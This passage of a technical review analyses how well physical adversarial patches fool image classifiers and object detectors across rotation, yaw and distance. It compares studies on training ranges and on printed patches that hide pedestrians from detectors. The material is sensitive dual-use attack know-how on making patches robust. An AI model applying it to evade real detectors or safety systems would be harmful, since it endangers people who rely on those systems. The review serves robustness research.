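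In both experiments the patch turned while the photograph behind it stayed upright, as if someone had stuck a poster up crooked. This doesn't match the pothole example that Lennon and colleagues use to motivate their test, since a pothole tilts the camera and therefore the whole picture. Yuan and Zhang did roll the camera, in 3D reconstructions of real scenes, and found that roll affected success less than most other changes of view. They attribute this to the patch keeping its area and its place on the object. Their patches were also trained for roll, with a default range of 20° either way. Tilting the object along with the patch may also have helped the attack, if the classifier is worse at recognising tilted objects.

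### Why the peak falls

Fendley and colleagues suggest that different regions of the pattern compete. The patch appears at many angles, but the optimisation always updates the same upright pattern. After a quarter turn clockwise, a cell from the top left corner appears in the top right, where a different colour might raise the target's score. Because the optimisation averages over both views, it has to use one colour for both. With a wide training range, the pattern ends up with regions that work reasonably well together at many angles but less well at each angle than they otherwise could.

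This explanation is plausible, but Fendley and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. One way to test it would be to measure how strongly the changes to the patch computed at different roll angles oppose each other.

Some later support comes from a different kind of attack. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) optimised patterns that cover a whole vehicle to hide it from object detectors. They argue that different viewpoints can require opposite changes to the pattern, which partly or completely cancel when averaged. Their remedy starts with the viewpoint where the attack performs worst, then removes from each later viewpoint's change any part that repeats or opposes the changes already processed.

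This lowered average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds the vehicle, from 11.75% to 8.63% for YOLOv3 and from 40.95% to 31.63% for Faster R-CNN. Simple averaging over views therefore left room for improvement. But the method removes both repetition and conflict, so the gain does not show how much harm conflict does. Conflict could be worse for a flat patch, since every view shows the same face, whereas opposite sides of a car can have different patterns.

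The training budget may also explain part of the lower peak. Lennon and colleagues gave every patch the same 6,400 views. All of these were upright for a patch trained at ±0°, but only a few hundred were within 10° of upright for a patch trained over the full range. Longer optimisation might remove some of the loss, but if regions do compete, some would remain however long it ran.

### Do the two papers disagree?

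Lennon and colleagues conclude that optimising over a larger range generally helps, and they present this as a contrast with Fendley and colleagues. For roll, the contrast is hard to see. Both papers report that including rotation in training lowers the peak and raises the average, which Lennon and colleagues measure as mAST. Lennon and both coauthors had also worked on the earlier paper, so they knew its results well.

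The difference is mostly in emphasis. The earlier paper's title, *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, emphasizes the loss of peak success, while mAST is designed to reward success across a broad range of poses. Whether peak or average success matters more depends on the poses in which a patch is likely to be seen. A road sign rarely appears more than a few degrees from upright, so a high peak would be more valuable there. A sticker on a floor could appear at any roll angle, so the average is the better guide. There may be a real difference for yaw, but Fendley and colleagues did not test it.

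### How much variation is enough

Yuan and Zhang compared four strengths of EoT for targeted attacks on image classifiers. They optimised each patch for one photograph of an object, placed it in a 3D reconstruction of the same scene, and measured its success from other viewpoints and distances. The main geometric settings and the results were:

| EoT setting | Views per step | Roll | Scale | Success away from the original view |
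|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | fixed | Almost none |
| Weak | 4 | ±5° | 0.95–1.05 | Slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | ±20° | 0.7–1.25 | Much better |
| Very strong | 16 | ±30° | 0.6–1.4 | No consistent gain over strong |

Yuan and Zhang interpret this to mean that the training range has to be wide enough to match the changes a real scene produces, and that widening it further helps little. The comparison does not isolate the effect of range, though, because the stronger settings also used more views at each step and varied brightness, blur and image compression more strongly.

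In a second comparison, patches trained with only geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) did nearly as well across viewing angles as patches trained with full EoT. Patches trained with only blur, noise and compression, or with only a simulated loss of camera resolution, had success rates close to zero at most angles and distances. Full EoT did better than geometric changes alone across distances, which makes sense because a distant patch loses fine detail, much as a blurred one does. The comparison does not show which geometric change mattered most.

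Patches trained without EoT did even worse than those in the ±0° row for roll, failing almost completely, but the two studies trained their patches differently. Lennon and colleagues always varied the photograph and the patch's position, even when they kept the roll at zero. Yuan and Zhang made their non-EoT patches from a single fixed image, so those patches may have depended on the exact background and position as well as on the pose. Even with EoT, patches made for one scene rarely worked on the same kind of object in another.

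The lack of a consistent gain from very strong EoT is also weak evidence about large viewing angles. That setting distorts perspective by a magnitude of 0.09, compared with 0.06 for strong EoT. If these numbers are fractions of the image size, as seems likely, neither setting narrows the patch nearly as much as 60° of yaw, which halves its width. Testing whether training can compensate for that much foreshortening requires including such angles in the training range, as Lennon and colleagues did when they extended it to 60° of yaw on either side.

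## The collapse of success near sixty degrees of yaw

Lennon and colleagues presented their yaw experiment at an International Conference on Computer Vision workshop in October 2021. The setup was the same as for roll: a white-box ResNet-50, 15 target classes in three tiers, 200 batches of 32 training images per patch, and a simulated camera with a 60° field of view at a distance of 7. The patch stayed upright but could appear anywhere in the image.

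The patches differed only in the range of yaw used in training. Lennon and colleagues trained some only on face-on views. For the others, they drew the yaw of each training view uniformly from a range of ±20°, ±40° or ±60°. They then tested every patch at 3° steps, inserting it into 320 photographs at each angle.

### Which angles the average covers

The paper gives two yaw ranges, and the meaning of the mAST depends on which is right. The general protocol mentions yaw from −180° to 180°, but the description of the yaw experiment divides a 180° range into 60 intervals of 3°, which fits −90° to 90°.

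The results themselves settle the matter. Success was zero by about 70° in almost every case. Had the average run over ±180°, a patch that fooled the network on every image out to 70° would have scored only 70/180 = 0.39, yet the best classes reached 0.52. Over ±90° the same perfect patch would score 70/90 = 0.78, so 0.52 is possible. The scores below therefore refer to ±90°:

| Training range of yaw | Five best classes | Middle five | Five worst |
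|---|---|---|---|
| ±0° | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| ±20° | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| ±40° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Training over a wider range clearly helped the best and middle classes, but the gains eventually shrank. Half of the best classes' gain came from the first step, to ±20°, and the last step, from ±40° to ±60°, added only 0.04. The middle classes gained most between ±20° and ±40°, where they improved by 0.11, and very little after that. Lennon and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal beyond about ±30°. No patch was trained at ±30°, however, and the middle classes' results suggest that returns diminish somewhat later for these classes.

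Training helped far more with roll than with yaw, raising the best classes from 0.08 to 0.81. One reason is that patches trained on a single upright, face-on view already tolerated more yaw than roll. They scored as if they always worked over a 61° band of yaw and a 29° band of roll. A patch yawed by 30° is still upright and keeps 87% of its width, so it looks much the same to the network.

The other reason is that yaw scores have a lower ceiling. A third of the test range lies beyond 60°, so a patch that always succeeded up to 60° and never beyond it would score 0.67. A yaw score of 0.52 is therefore better than it looks next to a roll score of 0.81.

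### A steep drop at 60° and zero by 70°

Lennon and colleagues report that success drops steeply once yaw reaches about 60° and falls to zero by 70° in almost every case. If the cutoff angle is the yaw beyond which a patch practically never succeeds, the cutoff in this experiment is nearer 70° than 60°. A patch's apparent width shrinks by about a third between those two angles.

A measured zero also has a margin of error. With 320 images at each angle, a patch that really works 1% of the time has about a 4% chance of never succeeding at a given angle. A 1% success rate is still effectively zero, though, and with this many images, chance could not produce a steep drop across several neighbouring angles.

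The mAST doesn't reveal where a decline begins, but it does set some limits. For the five best classes, and assuming equal success on both sides, the scores imply the following:

| Training range | Same score as perfect success out to | Highest possible average success within 60° | Furthest that 90% success could extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0° | 31° | 51% | 34° |
| ±20° | 39° | 65% | 43° |
| ±40° | 43° | 72% | 48° |
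| ±60° | 47° | 78% | 52° |

The last column is calculated by assuming that success stays at 90% up to some angle and is zero beyond it. For patches trained over ±60°, for example, that angle is 52°, because 0.9 × 52/90 gives their score of 0.52. Real success rates fall gradually, so they must drop below 90% at a smaller angle than this. Even the best classes, averaged together, had therefore started to fail before 60°.

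Success fell even earlier for patches trained only on face-on views, which averaged at most 51% within 60°. Patches trained under the same conditions for the roll experiment succeeded close to 100% of the time when seen straight on, at least for the best and middle classes. If the yaw patches started equally high, they must have lost much of that success well before 60°.

Wider training recovered a good part of this early loss. Lennon and colleagues observe that it widened the range of angles over which success stays at 90% or more, but hardly moved the angle at which success reached zero. Success therefore falls over fewer degrees, which may be why a collapse near 60° describes the widely trained patches so well and the patches trained face-on less well.

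The patches trained over ±60° are weak evidence for a cutoff on their own, because their success drops right at the edge of their training range and they might have failed only because they were not trained for the views beyond it. The patches with narrower training ranges make this less likely. If those trained over ±20° had no success beyond 70°, their score of 0.43 requires an average of at least 37% between 20° and 70°, outside their training range. They still worked at unfamiliar angles, but by 70° almost all of them had failed too.

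### Yaw and roll together

A crooked poster has both yaw and roll relative to a passing camera. Lennon and colleagues therefore trained patches on all 16 combinations of their four yaw ranges and four roll ranges. They tested each patch on a 21 × 21 grid of yaw and roll angles, for a total of 441 poses.

The paper describes the grid as covering ±180° of yaw and ±360° of roll. A roll range of ±360° would cover the full circle twice, so these numbers are probably the total widths of the ranges, with the ± signs added by mistake. If so, the grid has steps of 9° in yaw and 18° in roll.

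Success along each axis followed much the same pattern as in the separate experiments. The peaks in roll stayed at the same angles, and training over a wider range of yaw made the patches succeed over a wider range of yaw. Lennon and colleagues conclude that there are "minimal interactions" between the two rotations. The effect of yaw can therefore be roughly estimated without knowing the roll.

They reached this conclusion by comparing heatmaps and gave no numerical measure of interaction. The grid is also coarse near the cutoff. With steps of 9°, its only test angles between 50° and 75° are 54°, 63° and 72°, so it could easily miss a shift of a few degrees. Large interactions would probably have been visible, though.

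The absence of large interactions is informative because roll can change the direction in which yaw compresses the pattern. Yaw compresses an upright patch across its width. If the patch first makes a quarter turn in its own plane, the same yaw compresses its original height, and after an eighth of a turn it compresses the pattern along a diagonal. If the simulation applied the rotations in this order, a similar cutoff at every roll angle means that the direction of compression makes little difference. That would support the untested assumption that pitch has the same effect as yaw, but only partially, because a pitched patch, unlike a rolled one, stays upright in the picture.

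It is a little surprising that yaw and roll did not interfere more with each other during training. If these patches had the usual 6,400 training views, the widest setting, which covered 120° of yaw and the full circle of roll, had only about 15 views for each 10° by 10° block.

### Some target classes hardly work at any angle

The choice of target class affected success far more than the training range did. Among patches trained face-on, the best classes scored 0.34 and the worst 0.06. Training on yaw never raised the worst classes above 0.09, and widening the range from ±40° to ±60° lowered their score to 0.07. This does not quite fit the paper's general statement that a wider training range brought gains in all experiments.

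The drop of 0.02 may be due to chance. Each score in the table is based on about 96,000 test pictures (five classes, 60 angles and 320 images), so the sample of photographs is unlikely to explain the drop. But patch optimisation starts from a random state and uses random views, so a second run could easily give a slightly different result. Lennon and colleagues do not report repeated runs. The same caution applies to the middle classes' gain from 0.45 to 0.47.

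The worst classes also help little in locating a cutoff, because their success was low to begin with. A score of 0.07 is equivalent to about 10% success out to 60° and none beyond. Almost all the evidence for a collapse comes from the other ten classes.

Fendley and colleagues' earlier study of 100 randomly chosen classes gives a better idea of how common such poor targets are. When they placed patches at random positions in both training and testing, the 15 most effective classes succeeded on an average of 95% of images, the middle 15 on 84%, and the worst 15 on 35%. "Banjo" reached 98%, while "alp" managed 6%. A typical class is therefore much closer to the best than to the worst, so the three tiers in the yaw experiment do not represent equal thirds of ImageNet.

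Nobody has a tested explanation for these differences. Fendley and colleagues suggest that the target object's size, uniformity or flexibility might matter. The 2023 follow-up by Drenkow and colleagues names its 15 classes, again in three tiers, which allows a rough check. The lowest tier includes "alp" and "seawall", both large landscape features that do not naturally appear as a small object in a corner of a photograph. It also includes "T-shirt" and "academic gown", which change shape easily. But a mop does too, and "mop" was one of the best targets, scoring 0.60 for an ordinary static patch when the top score was 0.61, so flexibility cannot be the whole explanation.

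Too little training doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Drenkow and colleagues trained for eight times as many batches, and "alp" still scored only 0.11. They averaged their scores over distance with yaw fixed at zero, so those scores are not directly comparable with the yaw scores, but the ranking of the classes looks similar.

The relevant classes are the best targets for an attacker who is free to choose the wrong answer, but one who needs a particular answer, such as a certain speed limit, may have to use a class that hardly works even face-on.

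### The claim of a fundamental cutoff

The paper's abstract describes a "fundamental cutoff limit" in patch effectiveness that depends on out-of-plane rotation. Its conclusion describes a slightly different cutoff, where training over a wider range stops improving the patch beyond certain angles.

The near-universal failure at 70° is good evidence for a cutoff in effectiveness, at least under these conditions. The evidence for a cutoff in improvement is weaker. Gains shrank as the training range grew, but part of that was unavoidable. Face-on patches left a lot of room for improvement at moderate angles, but much of the room that remained after that was beyond 60°, which no training range reached.

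Lennon and colleagues tentatively attribute the collapse to foreshortening. They write that it "appears to be the consequence" of foreshortening, which is also "presumably" why the patches fail by 70°. They contrast this result with an earlier two-dimensional study by Fendley and colleagues, which found no comparable cutoff. The contrast favours their explanation, because roll does not squeeze the pattern, and training repaired most of roll's effects for the best classes.

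Still, foreshortening leaves the patch with fewer pixels, distorts its proportions, and makes it hide less of the photograph, so more of the real object stays visible and can raise the score of the correct class. Any of these changes could make the attack fail, and the yaw experiment varies them together. Testing a face-on patch at the matching distance would help separate the distortion from the other two.

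### What the experiment left out

Training stopped at ±60°, so the zeros at 70° all come from patches that were not optimised for that angle. Ji and colleagues have since used a training objective that covers −90° to 90°, but they were steering an image generator to make patches against object detectors, which is too different to show whether training at 70° would have helped here. Repeating the experiment with a training range of ±75° would be more informative.

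Training over a wider range of yaw might not be enough, because the optimisation maximises average performance across all the training views. Even with a range of ±60°, only about a sixth of those views had a yaw of more than 50°. If a change to the pattern helps at those angles but does more harm near face-on, it lowers the average, so the optimisation discards it. A patch can therefore fail at a steep angle even if another pattern would work there. To find out whether any pattern can succeed at 70°, researchers would have to optimise for that angle alone.

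The training was also short, with each patch going through its 200 batches once. Fendley and colleagues ran their ordinary opaque patches for 500 iterations so that the loss would converge, and Drenkow and colleagues used 1,600 batches. Neither group included out-of-plane rotation in its experiments, so the effect of longer training on success under yaw is unknown. It would probably raise success at moderate angles, but it is much harder to guess whether it would also change the angle at which success reaches zero.

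All the yaw results come from a single network, ResNet-50, and Lennon and colleagues do not report the size of the patch, so the 70° cutoff cannot be converted into a number of pixels. A larger patch or a network that takes higher-resolution images would preserve more of the pattern at the same angle. The cutoff could well be different in those setups and would need to be measured separately for each.

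Finally, the patches existed only on a computer. Lennon and colleagues list lighting, colour variation and scene geometry among the factors future work should model. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison of printed patches with flat digital overlays at angles beyond 45°, the prints succeeded far less often than the overlays within one metre (0.19% against 59.85%) but more often between one and three metres (66.89% against 55.60%).

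## Distance and apparent size

Moving a patch farther away shrinks it without the squeezing that yaw causes, so varying distance isolates the effect of size better than varying yaw does. Results are hard to compare because papers use "scale" for several different quantities.

### What "scale" can mean

A printed patch's physical size stays the same wherever the camera is. The patch also covers some number of pixels, some share of the image and, if it hangs on an object, some share of that object.

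A patch's pixel count, its share of the image, and its share of the person wearing it can change separately. Cropping a photograph around the patch raises its share of the image without adding pixels to the patch, while shrinking the whole photograph reduces the patch's pixel count without changing its share of the image. When the person walks away from the camera, the patch's pixel count and share of the image both fall, but it still covers the same share of the person.

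If a classifier always takes images 224 pixels wide, a patch's size in pixels corresponds to a fixed share of the image. A patch that spans 30% of the image's width, for example, is 67 pixels wide. Object detectors often take larger images. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) describes a patch of 100 × 100 pixels as covering 5.78% of a detector's input, which implies an image about 416 pixels wide. The same patch would cover 20% of ResNet-50's usual 224 × 224 input.

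"Resolution" is just as ambiguous. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that it can mean the number of pixels in an image or the area of ground that each pixel covers. A satellite photograph can contain a very large number of pixels and still show a car as a small smudge.

### Patches trained large and patches trained small

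Fendley and colleagues ran two experiments on scale, meaning the patch's size relative to the image. They used the same ResNet-50 and the same number of target classes as for roll, but kept the patches upright. In one experiment they extended the training range downwards from the largest size, and in the other they extended it upwards from the smallest. They then tested every patch over the full range of sizes.

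Success dropped sharply once the patch spanned less than about 30% of the image's edge, or 9% of its area. Training a patch at a large size and using it at a small one was more likely to work than the reverse.

Fendley and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels in each part of the pattern. A large patch has many, so no single pixel matters much, and the optimisation settles on shapes that survive shrinking. A patch trained at a small size can depend more on the exact values of individual pixels.

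Later work on coarse patterns supports this explanation. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly grouped a patch's pixels during training into small regions of uniform colour, called superpixels. In digital tests, their best pattern lowered the YOLOv2 detector's average precision to 16%, compared with 25% for a standard patch. Grouping the pixels only after training did not help. The coarser patterns also did better at most distances between 2 and 9 metres in a laboratory, where a screen displayed the patches in front of life-sized cardboard figures.

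But detail may not be the whole explanation. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, trained one patch at 30% of the size of a person's bounding box and another at 20%, then had both printed on T-shirts in two sizes. The camera filmed one wearer from two metres away. These are the shares of video frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer:

| | Printed large (35 × 25 cm) | Printed small (25 × 19 cm) |
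|---|---|---|
| Trained large | 43% | 22% |
| Trained small | 0% | 2% |

The patch trained small hardly worked at either printed size. If its only problem had been reliance on fine detail, it should have done well when printed small. Niederhut suggests that the optimisation may struggle to find useful changes to very small patches, so part of the asymmetry may be that training at a small size produces a worse patch. This evidence is only suggestive, because each combination was tested with one wearer and one shirt.

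Enlarging a finished patch can still make it more effective. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) reports that a 70 × 70 pixel patch succeeded on 74.2% of images, and that stretching it to 112 × 112 raised the success rate to 88.4%. Most of the gain came from the first step, to 84 × 84. Patches trained at the larger sizes did better than the stretched ones.

### Training over a range of distances

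Lennon and colleagues varied the simulated distance instead of setting the size directly. They kept the patch upright and face-on, trained it at a distance of 7 or over a range centred on 7, and tested it over a range ten units long. The mAST was:

| Training range of distance | Five best classes | Middle five | Five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 6–8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
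| 5–9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 4–10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

For the best classes, more than half of the total gain came from widening the training distance from exactly 7 to a range of 6 to 8. Over that range, the patch's apparent side length varies only from 12.5% shorter to 17% longer than at 7. Patches trained at one size are evidently sensitive to small changes in size, and a little variation in training removes much of that sensitivity.

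The benefit also extended beyond the distances used in training. A patch that always worked at the training distances, between 6 and 8 units, and never elsewhere would score 0.20. The best classes reached 0.53, so they must have succeeded on average at least 41% of the time over the other eight units.

Much of that success was probably at close range. Lennon and colleagues observe that larger patches did better than smaller ones even within the same training range. They explain that a larger patch can show more detail, fills more of the image, and is more likely to hide the object in the photograph.

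The worst classes improved here too, from 0.04 to 0.20, although training over wider ranges of yaw or roll had barely helped them. Perhaps these classes need a large patch. Widening the distance range from 7 alone to 4–10 adds views in which the patch has up to three times its original area and others in which it has as little as half. The experiment can't show which of these helped, because every range extended in both directions. Fendley and colleagues' design is better suited to finding out, because it extends the range one way at a time.

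The mAST does not show how well the patches worked near a distance of 10. At that distance, a face-on patch covers about as many pixels as a patch at a distance of 7 with 60° of yaw.

The simulation also differs from a real change of distance because it shrank only the patch, while the object in the photograph kept all its pixels. This is a fair model of a small poster in a large scene, but not of a sticker on a sign, where the sign would shrink as well.

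### Separating detail from coverage

Other experiments help separate Lennon and colleagues' three reasons. *Suppress with a Patch* compares each adversarial patch with a plain white one of the same size in the same place, to account for objects that the patch covers. Size still mattered after this correction. Patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels never exceeded 50% success, while those of 100 × 100 exceeded 90%, and enlarging them further made little difference. These figures are rough because they come from only eight test images.

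Niederhut varied the amount of detail while keeping constant the share of the picture the pattern covered. A shirt printed all over with a repeating pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of video frames at 1920 × 1080 pixels. Shrinking the frames to half their width and height lowered success to 79%, and shrinking them to a quarter lowered it to 7%. Coverage cannot explain this drop. Heavy JPEG compression, which also damages fine detail but keeps the pixel count, only lowered success to 74%.

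Both coverage and detail therefore matter. Neither test used ResNet-50, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the loom results.

### Why a fitted digital patch can be so small

Some digital attacks work with patches whose sides are far shorter than 30% of the image's edge. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to generate realistic-looking patches, then placed each one where a heatmap showed the strongest influence on the classifier's decision. They report the following results for a ResNet on ImageNet photographs. The image shares assume the photographs' standard width of 224 pixels.

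| Patch (pixels) | Share of image area | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.1% | 19.32% | 5.45% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 80.21% | 67.54% |
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 97.75% | 93.79% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 × 128 | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the one to compare with other targeted attacks. The third column is harder to interpret. ResNet-50 misclassified about 25% of the photographs before anyone added a patch, so an error rate of 19.32% makes sense only if Kazoom and colleagues excluded those photographs.

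These small patches depend heavily on position. A 32 × 32 patch at the heatmap's peak made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class 93.79% of the time, compared with 2.21% for a randomly placed one. Enlarging the randomly placed patch to 64 × 64 raised its success rate to only 5.63%. Some of the other results are erratic, such as randomly placed patches fooling another network, DenseNet-121, less often at 64 × 64 than at 32 × 32.

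For universal patches trained at random positions, Fendley and colleagues found that placement on the most influential part of the image gave only a slight gain, which was not statistically significant. These patches had to be larger to work across positions.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) goes further in fitting the patch to each image. Its attack optimises a new patch at every position and counts as successful if any position works. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothing, patches of 6 × 6 pixels succeeded on 60% of images. Patch size has to be judged relative to the image, since these pictures are only 28 pixels wide and a 6-pixel patch spans about a fifth of that width.

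A simple inequality explains part of the advantage. Let $g(p, x)$ be how well pattern $p$ works in photograph $x$. Then

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(p,x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_p\ g(p,x)\Big].$$

The left side is the best result when all photographs share one pattern, and the right side is the result when each photograph gets its own. Separate patterns can never do worse on average, and they usually do much better, because each one has to work against only one object and background.

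A digital patch also avoids the losses of printing and photography, and the attacker chooses its size in the image. The success of a fitted 32 × 32 patch therefore doesn't mean that a printed poster would work at a distance where it appears 32 pixels wide.

Results for patches meant for printing are closer to Fendley and colleagues' threshold. *TPatch* (2024) uses pixel size as a stand-in for distance and reports success near 100% against ResNet-50 at 64 × 64 pixels. If the input was the usual 224 pixels wide, the patch covered 29% of its width. These patches are designed to work only when the camera image is blurred in a certain way, so the close agreement may be partly coincidence.

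### Patches made for long distances

Printed patches have mostly worked at short range. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's average precision against a printed patch rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector continuously missed a pedestrian wearing an A4-sized patch only once the camera was within 4 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that was most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres.

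Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, argue that much of this weakness comes from poor simulation. Most training programs imitate distance by shrinking the patch, but a real distant object also looks hazier and blurrier, and the camera's software alters its colours. They modelled the haze as

$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

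where $I$ is the object's colour up close, $S$ is the colour of the sky near the horizon, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ depends on the air. As $d$ grows, the object's colour fades into the sky's. Their simulation then blurs the image before reducing it to fewer pixels, the same order as in a camera, and applies filters for brightness, contrast and sharpening. To fit the 15 adjustable parameters, they photographed 45 printed images at seven distances on five days.

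Better simulation also showed that patches tended to work either up close or at a distance, but not both. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a patch relies on its coarse shapes at both distances but needs different shapes for each. Fine texture is visible only up close, so they trained the coarse shapes mainly for distant views, then kept those shapes mostly fixed while adding texture for near views.

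People held the printed patches, which measured 72 × 50 cm, at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. On average, the detector YOLOv5 missed the person in 74% of images, compared with 22% without the two improvements. The better simulation accounted for most of the gain, raising the miss rate to 65% on its own.

When Cheng and colleagues tripled the strength of the random colour and noise changes in ordinary EoT, the average success rate fell from 22% to 10%, and at ten times the strength it was 8%. Training over a wide range of simulated views helps only if they resemble the real ones.

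They also tested the patch at eight other distances:

| Distance | Long-distance patch | Random pattern | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The detector missed almost everyone at 50 metres even without the patch, so the perfect score at that distance doesn't show that the patch worked. The patch does have an effect at 38 metres, and its average score over the six distances up to that point is still 74%.

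The patch did worst at 5 and 9 metres, where it covered the most pixels. Lennon and colleagues found the opposite. The result suggests that the conflict between near and far views remained despite the special training. Another important difference between the set-ups is that a person holding a patch appears to shrink along with it as distance increases, so moving closer adds detail but does not make the patch larger relative to the person.

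Distances in metres also mean little without the camera's field of view and image resolution. With the 60° field of view and 224-pixel image used for the earlier calculations, a 72 cm patch at 41 metres would be less than four pixels tall. A similar print hid a pedestrian from a detector working on a phone's photographs, but that result is not a reason to expect a patch to control ResNet-50 from that far away.

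### What more training cannot restore

Training a patch at several distances makes it less dependent on one exact size. If the simulation is realistic, training can also favour coarse shapes that survive haze and blur. But it cannot restore detail that the camera has not recorded. If a patch covers only a single pixel, for example, all patterns with the same average colour look identical.

How many pixels a patch needs depends on the task. In Bagley and colleagues' digital tests, patterns with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, roughly a 32 × 32 grid, were ineffective, and adding more brought no improvement. A patch may need much less detail to hide a distant pedestrian, because the person also has few pixels and the detector is already close to missing them. A patch that has to override a whole photograph lacks this advantage, since the rest of the scene can remain sharp while the patch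 shrinks.

An attacker can compensate for distance by printing a larger patch, since one twice as tall and wide covers the same number of pixels from twice as far away. A camera with a higher resolution or a longer lens also captures the patch in more pixels, so better equipment can make a distant patch more effective. In Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes, zooming in raised success until the effect levelled off or the surroundings no longer fitted in the picture.

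In tests of patches of different sizes and shapes, larger patches generally succeeded more often, while round and square ones performed about equally well. Patches of every size became less effective outside a favourable range of distances and when viewed at an oblique angle. A larger print can make up for the pixels lost to yaw, but the pattern still appears squeezed in one direction.

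## What printed patches do when photographed from many positions

Almost all the evidence on yaw so far comes from patches that were never printed. Printed patches take much longer to test, because someone has to put each one up and walk around it with a camera, so most physical tests cover few positions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, for example, reports success at just three angles (−30°, 0° and 30°), with 20 trials for each combination of angle and distance.

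Even large collections contain few steep views. For the public dataset *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers photographed 60 printed patches in public places. People who later judged the angles from the pictures found that only 15 of the 1,011 photographs showed a patch at more than 45°. The patches were meant to make object detectors report things that were not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Those made for the detector Faster R-CNN produced the chosen object in 21% of head-on photographs, 16% of moderately angled ones and none of the nine beyond 45°. Nine photographs are too few to establish a cutoff, because all nine would fail about one time in five even if the true rate were still 16%.

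### Measuring an operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang get around the shortage of photographs by rebuilding a real scene on a computer and moving a virtual camera through it. They call their method AdvScene. Its purpose is to measure a patch's operational envelope, which they define as

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta : S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of viewing conditions under study, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds under condition $\theta$ and 0 if it fails. Each condition consists of nine numbers: three for the direction the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for the zoom and any sideways or vertical shift of the image. In practice, Yuan and Zhang sample many conditions and report the success rate within each range.

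The researchers first photograph an unpatched object from many sides and build a 3D model from the pictures with a technique called Gaussian splatting. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) describes how this technique represents a scene as many soft, semi-transparent coloured blobs, which a program adjusts until they reproduce the photographs. To show the scene from a new position, the program projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends them.

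Next, Yuan and Zhang choose one picture as the *anchor view*, optimise a patch for it with existing methods, and add that patch to the 3D model. Because they know what the patch looks like from only one position, a coloured film floating in front of the object could look perfect from there and wrong from everywhere else. To prevent this, they fit a flat plane to the object's surface, place new blobs on the plane and limit how far the blobs can drift. Without these limits, the patch matched the anchor view slightly better, but its geometry was less consistent from other positions.

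### Seven printed patches

To test the method physically, Yuan and Zhang used three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday items (a binder, a book, a laptop and an envelope). For each object, they made a targeted patch against a Vision Transformer, a classifier that relates every square of an image to every other. They printed the patches, attached them and photographed them from many positions, taking an average of about 305 photographs per object. They then rendered the 3D model from the estimated camera position of each photograph.

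For comparison, they also tried a simpler simulation, in which they transformed the flat patch to suit each view and pasted it onto a rendering of the scene without a patch. The table shows how often each version produced the target class.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene rendering | Pasted overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
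| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Within a metre, the printed patches' success rate fell by about half from the first range of angles to the second, and to almost zero beyond 45°. Yuan and Zhang do not give the number of photographs in each row, but the 0.19% is almost certainly one success in 513 to 540 photographs. Two successes would require more than 1,000 photographs, about half the total, and the overall success rate could not then reach 45%.

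This is a much larger sample than Braunegg and colleagues' nine photographs, but it is less informative than 500 separate trials because neighbouring photographs of one object are very similar and there were only seven patches. The steep close-up views might come mostly from one or two objects.

### The same angles at two distances

Between one and three metres, the patches succeeded in 66.89% of views beyond 45°, slightly more often than from the front. This is surprising because a given angle narrows a flat patch by the same factor at any distance, and a closer camera records it with more pixels. If lost pixels were the main problem, the patches should have succeeded more often up close.

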